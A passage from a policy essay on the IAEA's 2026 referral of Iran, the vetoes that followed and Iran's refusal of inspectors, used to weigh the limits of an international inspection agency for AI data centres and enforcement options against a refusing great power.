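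The restored resolutions also require Iran to cooperate with inspectors, so in the Western view Iran is now breaking both a treaty and Security Council decisions. Restoring the resolutions has not brought the inspectors back.

#### The referral and the veto

The IAEA's statute obliges its Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board repeatedly delayed reporting Iran to give it time to change course, according to a joint statement by the United States and its European partners (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after finding the country in non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and 8 abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). One of the 35 members did not vote.

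Murphy (2026) of Reuters noted that it was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, but it imposed no new sanctions. Iran's foreign ministry said the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks can't explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the bombing began and which concerned much older questions. The ministry's argument is a better answer to the Board's newer complaint that inspectors had lost access. Reporter.gr reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, thought some governments backed the referral out of real concern about proliferation, while others saw a chance to increase the pressure on Iran.

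Eight days later the Council voted on an American proposal to renew for a year the panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel's role was to investigate breaches of the sanctions, such as arms deals, and not to inspect nuclear sites. It also had no members, because Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The National reported later that month that the United States wants a separate panel outside the UN. Such a panel could publish what its members knew, but it could not demand access to anything in Iran.

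#### What Iran has said since

Russia and China also opposed discussing Iran when the Council met on 27 October. They could not veto the discussion because the vote was procedural, and the Council put Iran on the agenda by 11 votes to 2, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi told the meeting that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding at the damaged sites, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

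On 13 November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had told the agency that the current security situation made even talks about resuming inspections impossible, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reported. Two days after the report, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the IAEA wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked.

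Iran has some reason to worry about this, because a report on which tunnels survived would help anyone planning another attack, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened one. Safety is a weaker excuse, because the United States and its European partners had already said in September that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged facilities (separate statement, UK government, 2026). Iran's case is also weaker for the sites that the 2025 strikes missed. Apart from the Bushehr units, there were ten such declared facilities, and Iran told the IAEA nothing about their status during the period that the agency's June 2026 report covers.

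AI inspections would create a similar danger, because a register of large data centres is also a list of targets. A government that expects an attack may refuse to submit a register even if it has nothing to hide.

Iran could still follow North Korea out of the NPT, though in mid-November withdrawal remained only a demand. Eleven days after the referral, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that a spokesman for the parliament's national security committee had argued earlier in the year that the treaty "has neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes.

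### Power or knowledge

A sceptic would say that power and self-interest explain nearly all of this. Iraq kept inspectors out for four years despite its duty to admit them, and gave way when an army was gathering to invade. Syria feared American bombs and surrendered the chemicals it had declared, then blocked questions about the rest once Russia was protecting it in the Security Council. North Korea cooperated because it wanted fuel oil. On this view, a treaty or a Council decision mostly records a bargain, and a government stops cooperating when the bargain no longer suits it.

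The sceptic better explains when inspectors got in, but even contested inspections produced knowledge that governments could not get in other ways. In 2003 the inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than the American and British intelligence agencies, which had far more money and years of satellite pictures. In North Korea, inspectors exposed a false declaration with a few samples. Inspectors could say almost exactly how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had in June 2025, while intelligence agencies with satellites have not publicly accounted for it since.

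These four countries are also a biased sample, because inspections went badly in all of them. Grossi told the Council that in 2025 IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and drew conclusions about 179 states. Most of those states let inspectors in without any threat of force. But most of them may have had nothing to hide, and it is hard to tell how many would have started a weapons programme without inspections.

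Both accounts can be true. A legal duty did not secure access when a determined government refused it, but it gave inspectors a baseline before the crisis and a standard for judging the refusal. The baseline would be less useful for AI. Governments can still use inspectors' 2025 measurement to estimate roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran might have hidden, because Iran can't make more without working centrifuges. A company can copy a model in minutes and build a much better one in a year, so a 17-month-old record of what it had would be mainly of historical interest.

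### Brundage on an "IAEA for AI"

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He thinks an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need access to the largest data centres and their supply chains, and enough credibility for nearly every government to trust its findings. He points out that the IAEA largely had both and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but this did not prevent the war.

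Brundage does not oppose an international agency, but he argues that it cannot settle what to do about a government that breaks the rules, or about dangers the rules don't cover. He thinks governments agree on a good deal, such as not wanting AI to go rogue or help people make biological weapons, and that audits could reassure rivals that everyone was meeting minimum standards. He also thinks compute should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because so few companies make the most advanced chips.

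He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not so easily check whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. An AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but it would have much more trouble tracking the thousandth. It might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing down automated AI research.

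The third difficulty is time. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. Even a change that took months would be too fast for the procedure the IAEA's Board followed. A data centre that needs 90 days for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could complete five in the 454 days between the Board's finding and its referral.

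He described an agency that had access in Iran but could not prevent a war. Since he wrote, the agency has lost most of that access because of the war. He also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. This suggests that the deal's limits and rewards matter at least as much as the inspectors. An AI treaty that offered only inspections would give a government little reason to keep allowing them once they became inconvenient.

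### What could follow an American or Chinese refusal

The table compares what governments have done when states refused inspectors with what they could do if a leading AI power refused. It assumes that the United States and China have both joined an AI inspection treaty.

| Response | Past use | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | North Korea, Iran | Possible, if the treaty body votes without a veto |
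| Suspension of voting rights | Syria, in the OPCW | Possible, if the treaty provides for it |
| Referral to the Security Council | North Korea, Iran | Possible, but either could veto what followed |
| UN sanctions | Iraq, Iran | Only if they had accepted a snapback procedure in advance |
| National sanctions and countermeasures | All four | Legally possible, but most countries would suffer more than their target |
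| Adverse inference | Iraq, North Korea | Possible, though it may be wrong |
| Force | Iraq, Syria, Iran | Not a realistic option |

In theory, a snapback procedure is the best way around a veto, because the United States or China would give up its veto before anyone accused it of anything. But the 2015 version that Russia and China accepted applied only to Iran, and they now reject the sanctions it restored. It's hard to see the United States or China accepting automatic sanctions on itself.

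Countermeasures between rivals are more plausible, since the United States and China can each hurt the other. In November 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended new limits on its exports of rare earths. The simplest response to a refusal would be for the other side to bar inspectors from its own data centres. The threat might prevent a refusal if both governments valued what they learned from inspections, but carrying it out would end inspections in both countries.

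In August 2022, Russia refused to resume inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Adverse inference, or treating a refusal as evidence of guilt, doesn't need the refusing state's cooperation or a vote in the UN Security Council. It worked reasonably well in North Korea, where inspectors already had samples that contradicted the country's declaration. It was a disaster in Iraq, where governments took Saddam Hussein's obstruction as proof of weapons he no longer had. An AI treaty could limit such errors by specifying in advance what a refusal would imply. For example, if a state refused to explain 2 million chip-hours,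 the agency could count them as undeclared training but could not conclude that the state had built a cyberweapon.

Nobody is likely to bomb data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia to enforce an inspection, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Force could be used against a weaker country, and the MIRI draft treaty allows for it. But the strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment equipment and left inspectors unable to find the uranium. Strikes on a data centre would destroy chips, but if someone had already copied the model's weights, inspectors would be even less likely to find the copy than the uranium.
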